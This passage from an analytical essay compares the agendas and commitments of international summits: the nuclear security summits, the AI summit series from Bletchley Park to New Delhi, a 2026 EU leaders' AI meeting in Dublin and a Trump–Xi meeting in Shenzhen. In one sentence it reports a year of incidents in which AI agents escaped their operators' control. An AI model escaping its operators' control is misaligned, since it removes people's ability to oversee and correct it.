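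The 2010 communiqué listed disarmament among the participants' shared goals but assigned no work on it. Egypt and Brazil came anyway, so the narrow agenda seems to have kept away few of the states that Washington invited. It did cause trouble in Vienna, where governments outside the summits resisted their conclusions. The Americans were still probably right to refuse a broader agenda. Nearly all the world's warheads belonged to the United States and Russia, which had just finished negotiating a treaty on them in private. Fifty governments could have added little to that in two days, and they would probably have quarrelled.

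The Seoul summit of 2012 shows that a host can widen an agenda without losing control of it. One addition was radioactive sources, the small quantities of material that hospitals use to treat cancer and industry uses to inspect welds. They can't produce a nuclear explosion, but terrorists could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Almost every country has some, so even a government with no plutonium or highly enriched uranium could make a useful promise about the sources in its own hospitals.

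The other addition followed the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, when a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems of three reactors. Separate officials usually deal with nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents, and nuclear security, which means preventing theft and sabotage. Fukushima made this separation look artificial, because a saboteur who cut the power could cause the same damage. The organisers addressed only this overlap and left the rest of reactor safety to the IAEA, whose members adopted an action plan that September.

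Both additions took time from the original subject, and a dirty bomb would kill far fewer people than a nuclear one. But officials had a year after the accident to write the new passages, the existing text on uranium and plutonium stayed in place, and nobody had to give up a promise made in Washington. These three conditions are a fair test for any proposal to broaden a summit.

### A late addition: the Dublin meeting

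On 3 November 2026, Costa invited the EU's leaders to meet in Dublin ten days later. He wrote on X that the focus would be AI: Europe's competitiveness, its "AI sovereignty" and its part in international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). AI was the only subject in the official summary of his invitation. By the day of the meeting, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed support for Ukraine as well as AI.

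Accounts differ on how Ukraine got onto the agenda. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the change to the arrival of two American envoys, who came from talks with Vladimir Putin to see President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Dublin. But Giorgia Meloni had already asked for a discussion of who should represent Europe in the peace talks. Costa confirmed her request in a reply on 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026). The envoys' arrival probably made Meloni's request impossible to postpone. If so, the AI agenda had been open to change from two days after the invitation.

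On the morning of the meeting, Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that the argument over the envoy would dominate the summit. The leaders still held their AI discussion. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, joined them for the part on competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, joined for the part on AI's social effects. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that a steering note outlined for them beforehand how far Europe depends on foreign suppliers for computing, chips and advanced models.

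| | AI | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A call for more investment and cooperation | A European team for the peace talks |
| Left open | Who pays | Whether the team was agreed or only proposed |
| Next discussion by leaders | 5 February 2027 | 26–27 November 2026 |

Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological ambitions and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting. She expected about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). In their account, the leaders did not say how governments and private investors would divide the cost. On Ukraine, Costa announced a team made up of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. He said the leaders had agreed on it, although the Council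 called it a proposal in its own summary.

There is little evidence that Ukraine displaced AI. Informal meetings of EU leaders don't normally adopt formal conclusions. The gigafactories were already held up by a dispute over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which an uninterrupted day in Dublin would hardly have resolved. The leaders reached a more definite result on Ukraine partly because they faced a narrow, urgent question that only they could answer, and nobody had put one like it to them about AI.

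The late addition may have reduced preparation and attention for AI more than it affected decisions. In the week before the meeting, leaders and their advisers had to prepare positions on the envoy, which left less time for a technology that many of them were discussing together for the first time. AI was protected because the leaders had a date to return to it, 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Costa also wants its effects on society to be central to the EU's Social Summit later that year. A host whose subject loses time to a crisis should secure a follow-up date before the leaders leave.

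### Disagreement about what the meeting is for

Sometimes the programme stays the same but the participants disagree about its purpose, which is harder to see from outside because the title doesn't change. In Geneva, "internet governance" was on everybody's agenda, but some governments wanted to move control of the naming system and others wanted to protect the existing arrangement.

The American, British and French governments had no shared purpose at the Paris AI summit. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while Britain wanted more about national security in the statement. Changing the draft to suit either the Americans or the British would have made it less acceptable to the other.

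Officials can fit a late addition into a programme if they have a few weeks, but more negotiating time won't necessarily resolve a disagreement about why leaders are meeting. The sous-sherpas' threat briefings were one way to deal with such a disagreement early. Another is to ask each government, before anyone drafts a text, which decision it wants its leader to take. If the answers don't overlap, the convener still has time to invite different states or plan a more modest meeting.

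### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

A new host can change the subject even when the participants stay the same. This has happened repeatedly in the AI series.

| Summit | Title | What the host added | What lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most advanced models; testing before release | First in the series |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and inclusion; safety commitments by companies | Safety as the only theme |
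| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, culture, energy use and investment | Severe risks, now a small part of a programme with five themes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Economic development, wider access to computing power, AI for science | Severe risks, now within one of seven working groups |

The Bletchley Declaration singled out the most capable general-purpose models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. South Korea kept that subject and added two others. France changed the agenda more. Its summit launched a coalition on AI's environmental effects and a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million, and the European Commission announced InvestAI there, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. India organised its meeting around "people, planet and progress", with "safe and trusted AI" as the subject of one working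 group.

There are good reasons to broaden the agenda. Most governments don't have a company that builds advanced models, so they have little to do at a meeting about restraining such companies. But many have schools, hospitals and farms that could use AI, and workers who might lose their jobs to it. Many more countries endorsed the broad text in New Delhi than the narrow one at Bletchley. The freedom to choose subjects has also helped the series keep finding hosts.

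The main objection is that adding delegations and subjects leaves less time for each. Suppose a two-day summit has ten hours for discussion, shared equally. If 28 delegations discuss a single subject, each gets about 21 minutes. If 100 delegations discuss five subjects, each gets 72 seconds per subject. Real summits use parallel sessions and many delegations stay silent, but a leader at the larger meeting still has far less opportunity to bargain over any one problem.

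Broadening the agenda can also push earlier work aside. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because he thought it gave too little attention to security risks as the technology advanced. He runs one of the companies concerned, which could bias him in more than one direction. Later events support him to some extent, because governments began to want safety back on the agenda not long after the summits had reduced its place there. By November 2026, after a year of incidents in which AI agents escaped their operators' control, Stanciuc could describe safety as "suddenly everyone's agenda item".

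Adding subjects to the agenda is therefore much easier to justify than dropping one. When Seoul widened the nuclear agenda in 2012, the sous-sherpas kept working on uranium and plutonium, and the previous communiqué remained the starting point. The AI hosts each began again with a new title and new themes. One part of the original AI agenda was partly protected: the scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has its own writers and came out before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. Switzerland, which hosts in 2027, or a later host could protect the negotiations on severe risks in a similar way, by giving them a fixed session and officials who stay in place from one summit to the next.

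### Signs that an agenda is not ready

The clearest sign of an unsettled agenda is that nobody has circulated a draft. A host may have announced themes, speakers and a venue without being able to say which text leaders will approve. This was the case in Dublin, where leaders had a steering note to discuss but no decision to take. The lack of a draft does no harm at an informal meeting, provided nobody expects a decision from it.

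Once a draft exists, the brackets around disputed text are a better guide, though their position matters more than their number. The Geneva drafts were full of brackets in September 2003, and states still adopted both texts on time. Most brackets mark differences of wording that officials will eventually settle. Brackets around text on money or control of an institution usually need a decision from someone more senior. If those remain a month before the summit opens, the most likely result is a postponement or a vague sentence.

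The same cases show a few other signs. Delegates may be using an important term without having agreed on what it means. The organisers may have to add a negotiating session, or a subject everyone thought was settled may return on the last afternoon. The official description of the meeting may also change between the invitation and the opening, which is easy to check and often revealing.

A summit can still produce a text despite these signs. In Tunis, negotiators reached a deal on the internet only the night before the opening, and leaders adopted it that week. But the signs do predict a thinner text, with the hardest question left out or moved elsewhere. A host can prepare by setting a date, perhaps six weeks before the opening, after which any passage still in brackets goes to a working group with named members and a deadline. In Geneva, governments chose a working group only in the last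 days, then took eleven months to set it up, which left it about eight months to do its work.

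## What a first summit can commit states to

After settling the subject and the draft, officials must decide whether the result will legally bind their governments. A first summit can produce binding commitments if negotiators have finished a treaty text before the leaders arrive. Otherwise, leaders nearly always make political commitments.

Leaders have the legal authority to go further, but they need a treaty text to sign. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign for their countries without showing written authorisation.

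### Binding or political

In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal grade an agreement by how far it legally binds states (obligation), how exactly it defines what they must do (precision) and how much authority it gives an outside body to interpret the rules and settle disputes (delegation). Hard law ranks high on all three. Soft law is weaker on at least one, so the term covers both a vague treaty and a precise pledge without legal force.

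Commitments can be rated on obligation (O), precision (P) and delegation (D), with a capital letter for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one. Resolution 1540 is binding but vague, and a committee reviews national reports, so it rates roughly {O, –, d}. Ukraine's 2010 uranium pledge is {–, P, –}, and most summit communiqués are {–, –, –}.

A binding commitment mainly makes a government's promise more credible. A government that breaks one treaty gives other states reason to doubt that it will keep the rest. Officials and courts at home also have grounds to carry out a treaty after the leader who signed it has left office, and a government that wants to escape it has to argue about what the words mean.

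Binding commitments take longer to negotiate and limit governments' freedom of action. Some governments won't accept an outside body's judgment on matters close to their security. Binding rules are even harder to accept when the technology is new, because no government can be sure what a rule will require of it in five years. Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law helps in these conditions because states can agree on it sooner and learn from it before they accept firmer commitments.

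States can agree on a declaration much faster than a treaty. Britain took five months to get from Sunak's announcement of the summit to the Bletchley Declaration. Negotiators drafted the UN climate convention quickly for a treaty, but that still took fifteen months, and the convention took almost two more years to enter into force.

There are two reasons not to treat binding form as a measure of success. First, George Downs and two colleagues argued in 1996 that governments comply with many treaties because those treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Second, binding and political texts can undermine each other. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adds this possibility to the more familiar view that they are alternatives or complements. A government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a political text that conflicts with it.

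### How to recognise a binding text

Whether a document is called a declaration or an agreement is a poor guide to its legal force, because either can be binding or non-binding. Lawyers look for signs that the parties meant to create a legal obligation. The clearest sign is a set of closing articles on signature, ratification and entry into force. Treaties also tend to use "shall" for what states must do, while political texts tend to use "should", "encourage" or "endeavour".

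States sometimes say explicitly whether a text is a treaty. In Helsinki in 1975, the leaders of 35 states from both sides of the Cold War adopted the Final Act, a long text on borders, trade and human rights. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration under the UN Charter's article on treaties. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague still used its human rights passages against their own governments. Abbott and Snidal cite it as a text whose long-term importance American negotiators underestimated.

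A state can also bind itself through a promise it makes alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly said it would, intending to be bound. A house gift could in theory have the same effect, but a court would have to find that the government intended a legal obligation. That is hard to show when the summit's documents describe its commitments as voluntary.

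### Geneva, 2003

Neither text adopted in Geneva is binding by these tests. The Declaration of Principles has no article on ratification, and most of its paragraphs describe what the information society should be like.

Much of what leaders agreed in Geneva restated older promises. They reaffirmed the right to freedom of opinion and expression in the words of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most of the states there were already legally bound to respect that right under a UN covenant adopted in 1966. In the Plan of Action, leaders urged rich countries to move towards giving 0.7% of national income in aid, a target the General Assembly had set in 1970. Restating a promise can be worthwhile, since some governments would have liked weaker language on free expression, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything more.

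The plan's new content was a list of ten targets for 2015, including connecting villages, schools and hospitals, and bringing communications technology within reach of more than half the world's people. The negotiators called them "indicative" and wrote that they "may be taken into account" when governments set their own. No state had to connect a given number of villages, so if the world missed a target, no one could say which government had failed.

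Leaders made their firmest requests to the UN Secretary-General, who was to set up the working group on internet governance and the review of finance, with deadlines for both.

### Washington, 2010

The leaders who met in Washington adopted a communiqué and a work plan, and about two thirds of the governments brought house gifts. None of these created a legal obligation. The work plan calls itself "a political commitment" that states would carry out "on a voluntary basis".

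Most of the communiqué restates earlier positions. Leaders reaffirmed that each state is responsible for securing its own material, recognised the IAEA's central role, and encouraged converting reactors where feasible. They also joined Obama's call to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. That was new as a shared goal, but they didn't define "vulnerable" or "secure", so no government could tell from the text what it had to finish by 2014.

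Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, reports that references to military material were among the main difficulties in the negotiations. The leaders' final wording in 2010 made states responsible for all their nuclear material, including material in weapons, but the leaders assigned no work on military stocks.

The work plan was more detailed, and the 2010 Washington summit was the only one of the four to produce one. As Loukianova summarises it, participants promised to keep ratifying and carrying out two treaty texts from 2005, promote compliance with Resolution 1540, support the IAEA, tighten their own regulations, reduce the use of highly enriched uranium and train staff together. Nearly all of this referred to rules that existed before the summit. A state that hadn't yet ratified the treaties was making a political promise to accept binding obligations later. The plan had few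 dates, and leaders had to add some in Seoul two years later.

The house gifts contained most of the new promises. The Arms Control Association counts 67 of them from 30 countries and estimates that governments had carried out about 80% before the Seoul summit. A high completion rate partly shows that governments chose pledges they expected to keep, a point Downs and his colleagues made about treaties.

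The occasion also produced one binding instrument. Hillary Clinton and Sergey Lavrov, the American and Russian foreign ministers, signed a protocol committing each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Their officials had finished the text in advance. The protocol amended an agreement from 2000, which Russia suspended in 2016 as relations with the United States worsened.

### Ukraine's uranium

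American officials had tried for years to persuade Ukraine to give up its highly enriched uranium, which Soviet-era institutes held in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol. Ukraine pledged to do so at the same summit. President Viktor Yanukovych met Obama on 12 April 2010, the day the summit opened, and their joint statement announced that Ukraine would get rid of all its stocks by the next summit, with American technical and financial help.

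Removal took several steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2010 | Yanukovych makes the pledge in Washington |
| May 2010 | About 56 kg leaves for Russia in spent fuel |
| December 2010 | About 50 kg of unused fuel follows |
| September 2011 | The United States agrees to build a new research facility in Kharkiv |
| March 2012 | The last shipment leaves, days before the Seoul summit |

The total was about 234 kg, enough for several nuclear weapons. By the end of 2010 Ukraine had removed about 106 kg, or 45%, slightly short of the half it had promised for that year.

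Ukraine's pledge to give up its uranium worked unusually well as a political commitment that wasn't legally binding. Officials could weigh the material it covered. In return, the United States paid for the shipments, supplied fuel that couldn't be used in weapons and built the Kharkiv facility. Once the uranium had gone, a later Ukrainian government couldn't easily reverse the decision. A promise to guard a stock properly for the next thirty years has none of these advantages and would gain more from being legally binding.

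It's harder to say how much of this the summit caused. Loukianova notes that sixteen countries and Taiwan had already given up all their weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2009, mostly through US-led programmes. Ukraine might eventually have done the same without the summit, but it had resisted for a long time and acted soon after its president promised to do so in front of other leaders. The summit therefore probably brought the removal forward by at least a few years.

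### Bletchley Park, 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is a political text. Its signatories "resolve", "affirm", "encourage" and "look forward", and recognise that their approaches may differ according to national circumstances and laws.

The Bletchley Declaration's statement that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" follows principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted in 2019. The new part was a shared description of the danger. Governments including the United States and China accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They also said that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

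The signatories made few promises about their own conduct. They agreed to identify risks together, build policies in their own countries in response, support a network of scientific research and meet again in 2024. Only the promise to meet again can be checked with a simple yes or no. Britain and the United States also announced that week that each would set up an institute to test advanced models. These announcements were closer to "house gifts", the voluntary pledges that individual states bring to a summit, and they were more concrete than anything in the declaration.

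The declaration's definition of frontier AI shows why a binding agreement would have been risky. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read literally, this fixes the threshold at the level of November 2023, which many cheap and freely downloadable models have since passed. Because the declaration isn't binding, officials can ignore the literal reading and apply the definition to the most advanced models now. Under a treaty, they would have had to regulate a vast number of ordinary systems or negotiate an amendment. A better treaty could have included a way to update the threshold, but 28 governments would have needed more than five months to agree on who should update it.

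### Conferences that did bind states

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 looks like the clearest counterexample. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called it to limit armaments, and 26 states took part. Although it was the first meeting of its kind, it adopted binding limits on new weapons. States that accepted them agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and not to use bullets that expand in the body.

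But the negotiators were diplomats, soldiers and lawyers with written authority to sign, not monarchs or prime ministers. They met for ten weeks, from 18 May to 29 July, whereas leaders spent two days in Washington or at Bletchley Park. For the rules of war on land, the delegates could also start from an unratified draft left by the 1874 Brussels conference.

Even so, they failed at the tsar's main purpose, which was to limit armies and military budgets. They could agree only that restraint was desirable. The bans they did adopt had gaps. The United States refused to sign the ones on gas and bullets. The gas ban covered only projectiles, so when German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, Germany could argue that the ban did not apply.

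The balloon ban is the most useful precedent for a new technology. William Crozier, an American army captain, proposed the five-year limit because balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much military use but might become precise enough to shorten wars. Governments that would have refused a permanent ban could accept one that expired before they knew what they were giving up. A short term is one way to make a binding rule about a technology that nobody yet understands, but the rule expires around the time the technology starts to matter.

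Leaders attended the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and more than 150 states signed the climate convention there. Negotiators had adopted the text in New York on 9 May, after talks that began in February 1991. A leader's hesitation about attending can also influence a treaty. President George H. W. Bush confirmed that he would go to Rio only after negotiators had dropped firm targets for cutting emissions. The convention was legally binding, but it committed states to little more than an aim of returning emissions to earlier levels.

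The Rio summit's own texts were political: a declaration of principles, a long programme called Agenda 21 and a set of principles on forests. Many governments had wanted a forest treaty but could not agree on one in time, and the official title of the forest principles begins with "Non-legally binding".

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that negotiators should speed up their work on arms control. Another summit, in Reykjavik, ended without an agreement before they signed the treaty in December 1987 that eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Talks on those missiles had begun in 1981, so the leaders also relied on several years of earlier work.

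The Geneva meeting produced one binding agreement, on scientific, educational and cultural exchanges. Officials had prepared it, and neither side's security depended on it. A convener who wants a signed agreement from a first summit can look for a similar subject, as long as nobody mistakes the agreement for progress on the main issue.

The first summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, in Moscow in May 1972, is a stronger exception. They signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on the missiles themselves, both central to the security of the two countries. But their negotiators had been working since November 1969, and the leaders had only a few points left to settle.

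A finished draft seems necessary for a binding result when the meeting lasts only a few days, but it isn't sufficient. Negotiators had worked on the Helsinki Final Act for almost two years, long enough for a treaty, but their governments chose a political text because they didn't want legal obligations on borders and human rights.

### What Trump and Xi said they agreed in Shenzhen

Leaders can also reach an understanding without putting it in a joint document. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was their third summit of the year, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but AI was still a fairly new subject in their talks.

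In September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said Xi had agreed to use it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump did not seem to want new rules. On the day of the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*, 2026).

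A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the strongest claim about its results. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He called this a major achievement of the trip.

China's official account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), instead attributes to Xi the statement that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Its passage on what the two sides agreed doesn't mention AI. It describes Trump as wanting more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

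| Point | American side | Chinese account | Joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI always under human control | Not in Bessent's account as a general rule | Xi's proposal | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation on AI | Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation | Both presidents in favour | Not mentioned |

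The joint text in the table is the declaration that Trump and Xi issued that day with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, on UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. The three presidents repeated the sentence about nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on 41 years earlier. Their 90-minute meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

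Other reports suggest some common ground but don't define it any more precisely. BigGo Finance describes an agreement to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and says Trump did not go into a definition of superintelligence. The presidents' public positions were further apart. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning about regulation with Xi's call for human control.

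Bessent also gave more than one version of the military understanding. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human to be involved when a drone picks a target, while the second might let the drone pick its own target if a human had approved the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

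An unwritten promise can bind a state under international law. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a spoken assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. The minister had made a note of what he said, so the judges knew what he had promised. A treasury secretary's televised summary of a conversation is much weaker evidence that either president meant to be bound when the other government describes the conversation differently.

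An unwritten understanding can work as a political commitment. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey but refused to put the promise in writing. It removed them within six months, and the Soviet Union could see that they were gone. But neither China nor the United States can see whether the other's officers made a decision or merely approved one that software had already made. When neither side can check an understanding, it matters more that both have agreed to the same words.

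Joe Biden and Xi did better on this point in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so either could quote the other's, although the accounts weren't a treaty or even a joint statement. If Bessent's description is accurate, officials could do the same for military AI by publishing one agreed sentence, which would also show whether the agreement covers all decisions or only major ones.

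### First summits compared

A convener with less than a year to prepare and no draft treaty should plan for a political text, and put most of the effort into pledges that each government can carry out alone and others can check. In the table, "first summit" means the first in its series or the first between the two leaders named.

| Meeting | Draft ready beforehand | Time available | Form of outcome | Binding |
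|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 1899 (no leaders present) | Only on the laws of land war | About ten weeks | Three conventions and three declarations on weapons | Yes, for states that ratified |
| Nixon and Brezhnev, Moscow, 1972 | Yes, nearly complete | Two and a half years of talks, then nine days | Missile defence treaty and interim agreement | Yes |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Yes | Almost two years of talks, then three days | Final Act | No, by choice |
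| Reagan and Gorbachev, Geneva, 1985 | Only on exchanges | Three days | Joint statement and exchanges agreement | Only the exchanges agreement |
| Earth Summit, Rio, 1992 | Yes, for the climate convention | Fifteen months of talks, then twelve days | Convention open for signature; declaration, Agenda 21 and forest principles | Only the convention, once in force |
| Information society, Geneva, 2003 | Yes | Seventeen months of drafting, then three days | Declaration and plan of action | No |
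| Nuclear security, Washington, 2010 | Yes, for the communiqué and work plan | Twelve months, then two days | Communiqué, work plan and house gifts | No |
| AI, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Yes | Five months, then two days | Declaration | No |

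## Making summit commitments last

After a summit, officials with plenty of other work have to carry out their leaders' promises. A promise is more likely to last if someone is responsible for it, it has funding and a reporting date, another summit is coming, and a permanent body agrees to take over the task. Until 2016, the nuclear security summits relied mainly on sherpas, progress reports and the prospect of the next summit. After permanent bodies took over the work, countries carried out their commitments more slowly.

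### What keeps a promise alive

In the nuclear series, the sherpa who had negotiated a government's pledge usually had to explain to the other sherpas two years later what had become of it. Two years after the last summit, Holgate wrote that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

Before the 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul, governments rejected a common reporting form, and some objected to reporting at all on promises that were not legally binding. Even so, more than 90% of participating governments submitted national reports in 2012 and again in 2014, according to *Accomplishments of the Process* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). Until then, most had said little more about nuclear security than a paragraph in a speech at the IAEA. Without a common form, a government could describe a training course at length and leave out a missed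 deadline, although Davenport says that checks against public sources showed the reports to be honest.

The next summit gave officials a deadline. Gary Samore of the Obama White House told Tobey that the meetings' main value was to create "an action forcing event". A deadline helps when a reactor conversion is ready to go ahead but lacks a final approval. It helps less with the ongoing work of guarding a site properly.

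Some money came from richer participants, as when the United States paid for Ukraine's uranium shipments, and some came through the IAEA. Between 2011 and 2016, the agency's regular budget for nuclear security rose from €4.1 million to €5.4 million a year, while voluntary contributions rose from €18 million to €47.5 million. By 2016, about nine tenths of the agency's nuclear security funding came from donors who could stop giving at any time.

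A permanent body has staff and meets whether or not a president is interested. But its members have to want the task, and they may have other priorities.

### How gift baskets worked

Any participant in the nuclear summits could draft a gift basket with whatever content it chose, present it at a planning meeting and ask other states to sign. Cann, Davenport and Parker found that the baskets of 2012 and 2014 each attracted between 3 and 35 states. In one of the smallest, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States promised to keep securing a former Soviet nuclear test site.

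Participants offered 13 baskets in Seoul, 14 in The Hague and 21 in Washington in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association. More than half of the Hague baskets continued one from Seoul. The signatories reported what they had done since 2012 and added steps to finish by 2016. By the end, 51 of the 53 participating states had signed at least one basket.

Davenport thinks the most successful baskets, or joint pledges by groups of states, set deadlines and required reports. States that signed the one on nuclear smuggling had to report what they had done since the previous summit, and all of them reported something. Its organisers published a list of the actions each country had taken. The basket on information security listed 13 voluntary actions, and an annex showed which ones each state had taken. Governments could still choose the easiest actions, but everyone could see which ones they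 had left out. The reporting probably helped, though governments that expected to do well may also have been more willing to sign.

Other baskets required very little. In 2016 more than two dozen countries signed one on insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by a facility's own staff. *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (Roth, 2024) points out that it does not commit them to any specific measures, even those the IAEA recommends. Belgium and the United States revised it in 2024 without adding any such commitment.

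Critics of gift baskets argue that they let some countries get far ahead of others, which is a problem because thieves can look for the worst-guarded site. Rohlfing, in *Nuclear Security Summits*, accepts that common rules are also needed, but sees no reason to choose between them and baskets. Egel suggested in 2016 that the method might work mainly for easy improvements. The best evidence against this is that China and India, which had both been wary of joint pledges, signed the demanding Hague basket on IAEA security recommendations, though two years late.

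Participants in the Nuclear Security Summits eventually opened eleven of their joint commitments, known as gift baskets, to every IAEA member by publishing them as circulars, but few more states signed. By mid-2021, ten of the eleven had gained between one and three new signatures each, mostly from states that had attended the summits. Few other states signed even the circulars on detecting nuclear material or protecting radioactive sources in hospitals, which would suit almost any country.

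### Counting what the nuclear summits delivered

People usually quote a figure of 935 national commitments for the four summits. It comes from *An Overview of State Actions to Curb Nuclear Terrorism* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), which reports between 8 and 30 for each state. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives a much lower total, with just over 260 at the first three summits and nearly 90 more at the last.

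The two counts probably differ because they use different definitions. The researchers worked mainly from national progress reports, in which governments described both completed and planned actions. Argentina's entry, for example, includes hosting a preparatory meeting for the Seoul summit. The smaller number is a better basis for judging whether governments kept their commitments, because an action announced only after it was finished doesn't test whether a government follows through.

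Governments fulfilled their pledges quickly at first. After one year, they had completed roughly 60% of those made in 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Arms Control Association (2012) found that the share had reached about 80% by February 2012. Some sources give a figure of more than 90%, but it seems to include pledges still under way. In March 2016, the White House said that governments had carried out over three quarters of the pledges from the first three summits. Davenport believes that nearly all of the 935 pledges were complete or in progress by early 2018, though some had changed and nobody can give an exact percentage.

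Estimates of the material removed or eliminated also vary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) gives a higher figure for four years than Cann, Davenport and Parker give for six.

| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,500 kg | 2010 to early 2016 | Cann, Davenport and Parker |
| More than 2,400 kg | 2010 to early 2014 | The White House |
| More than 3,000 kg | 2010 to 2016 | Tobey |

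The American total for 2014 includes both material that officials helped to remove and material they confirmed other countries had dealt with. None of the three sources gives enough detail to reconcile the numbers, so "over 1,500 kilograms" is the safest claim.

That is a small part of the world's stock. Tobey puts the total at 1,873 tonnes, of which about 17%, or roughly 318 tonnes, is civilian. The summits dealt with about 0.5% to 1% of that civilian material, depending on the count used. The number of places holding material matters more than the weight, however, because a crude bomb needs only tens of kilograms and thieves cannot steal material from a country that has none. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and Holgate now counts 22.

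The main legal result was the amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, which entered into force on 8 May 2016. The original treaty covered civilian material in international transit, and the amendment extended it to material in domestic use and storage. Tobey notes that the amendment sets no specific standard for how secure the material must be. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, wrote in 2018 that only a small portion of the parties had sent the IAEA the information about their laws that the treaty requires. Governments reported more fully on their voluntary summit pledges than they did under this binding requirement.

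### What was already under way

The programmes that removed most of the uranium began before the summits. Tobey reports that by the end of 2008, American officials had helped to convert 52 research reactors and move nearly two tonnes of material into secure storage. Some achievements listed for the summits had nothing to do with them. The Arms Control Association's list for The Hague includes a deal that turned 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel, but the American and Russian governments had signed it in 1993 and were already due to finish around the time of the summit.

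Some of the work even slowed. Eighteen reactors switched away from highly enriched uranium in the five years before 2009, and nine in the five years after. The remaining reactors were harder to convert, and more of them closed instead. But American spending on the work also fell, and a few weeks before the last summit Obama asked Congress to cut it by 24%.

The treaty amendment allows a rough test of the summits' effect, because many states that ratified it had never attended one:

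| | Summit participants | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified by March 2010 | 18 | 16 |
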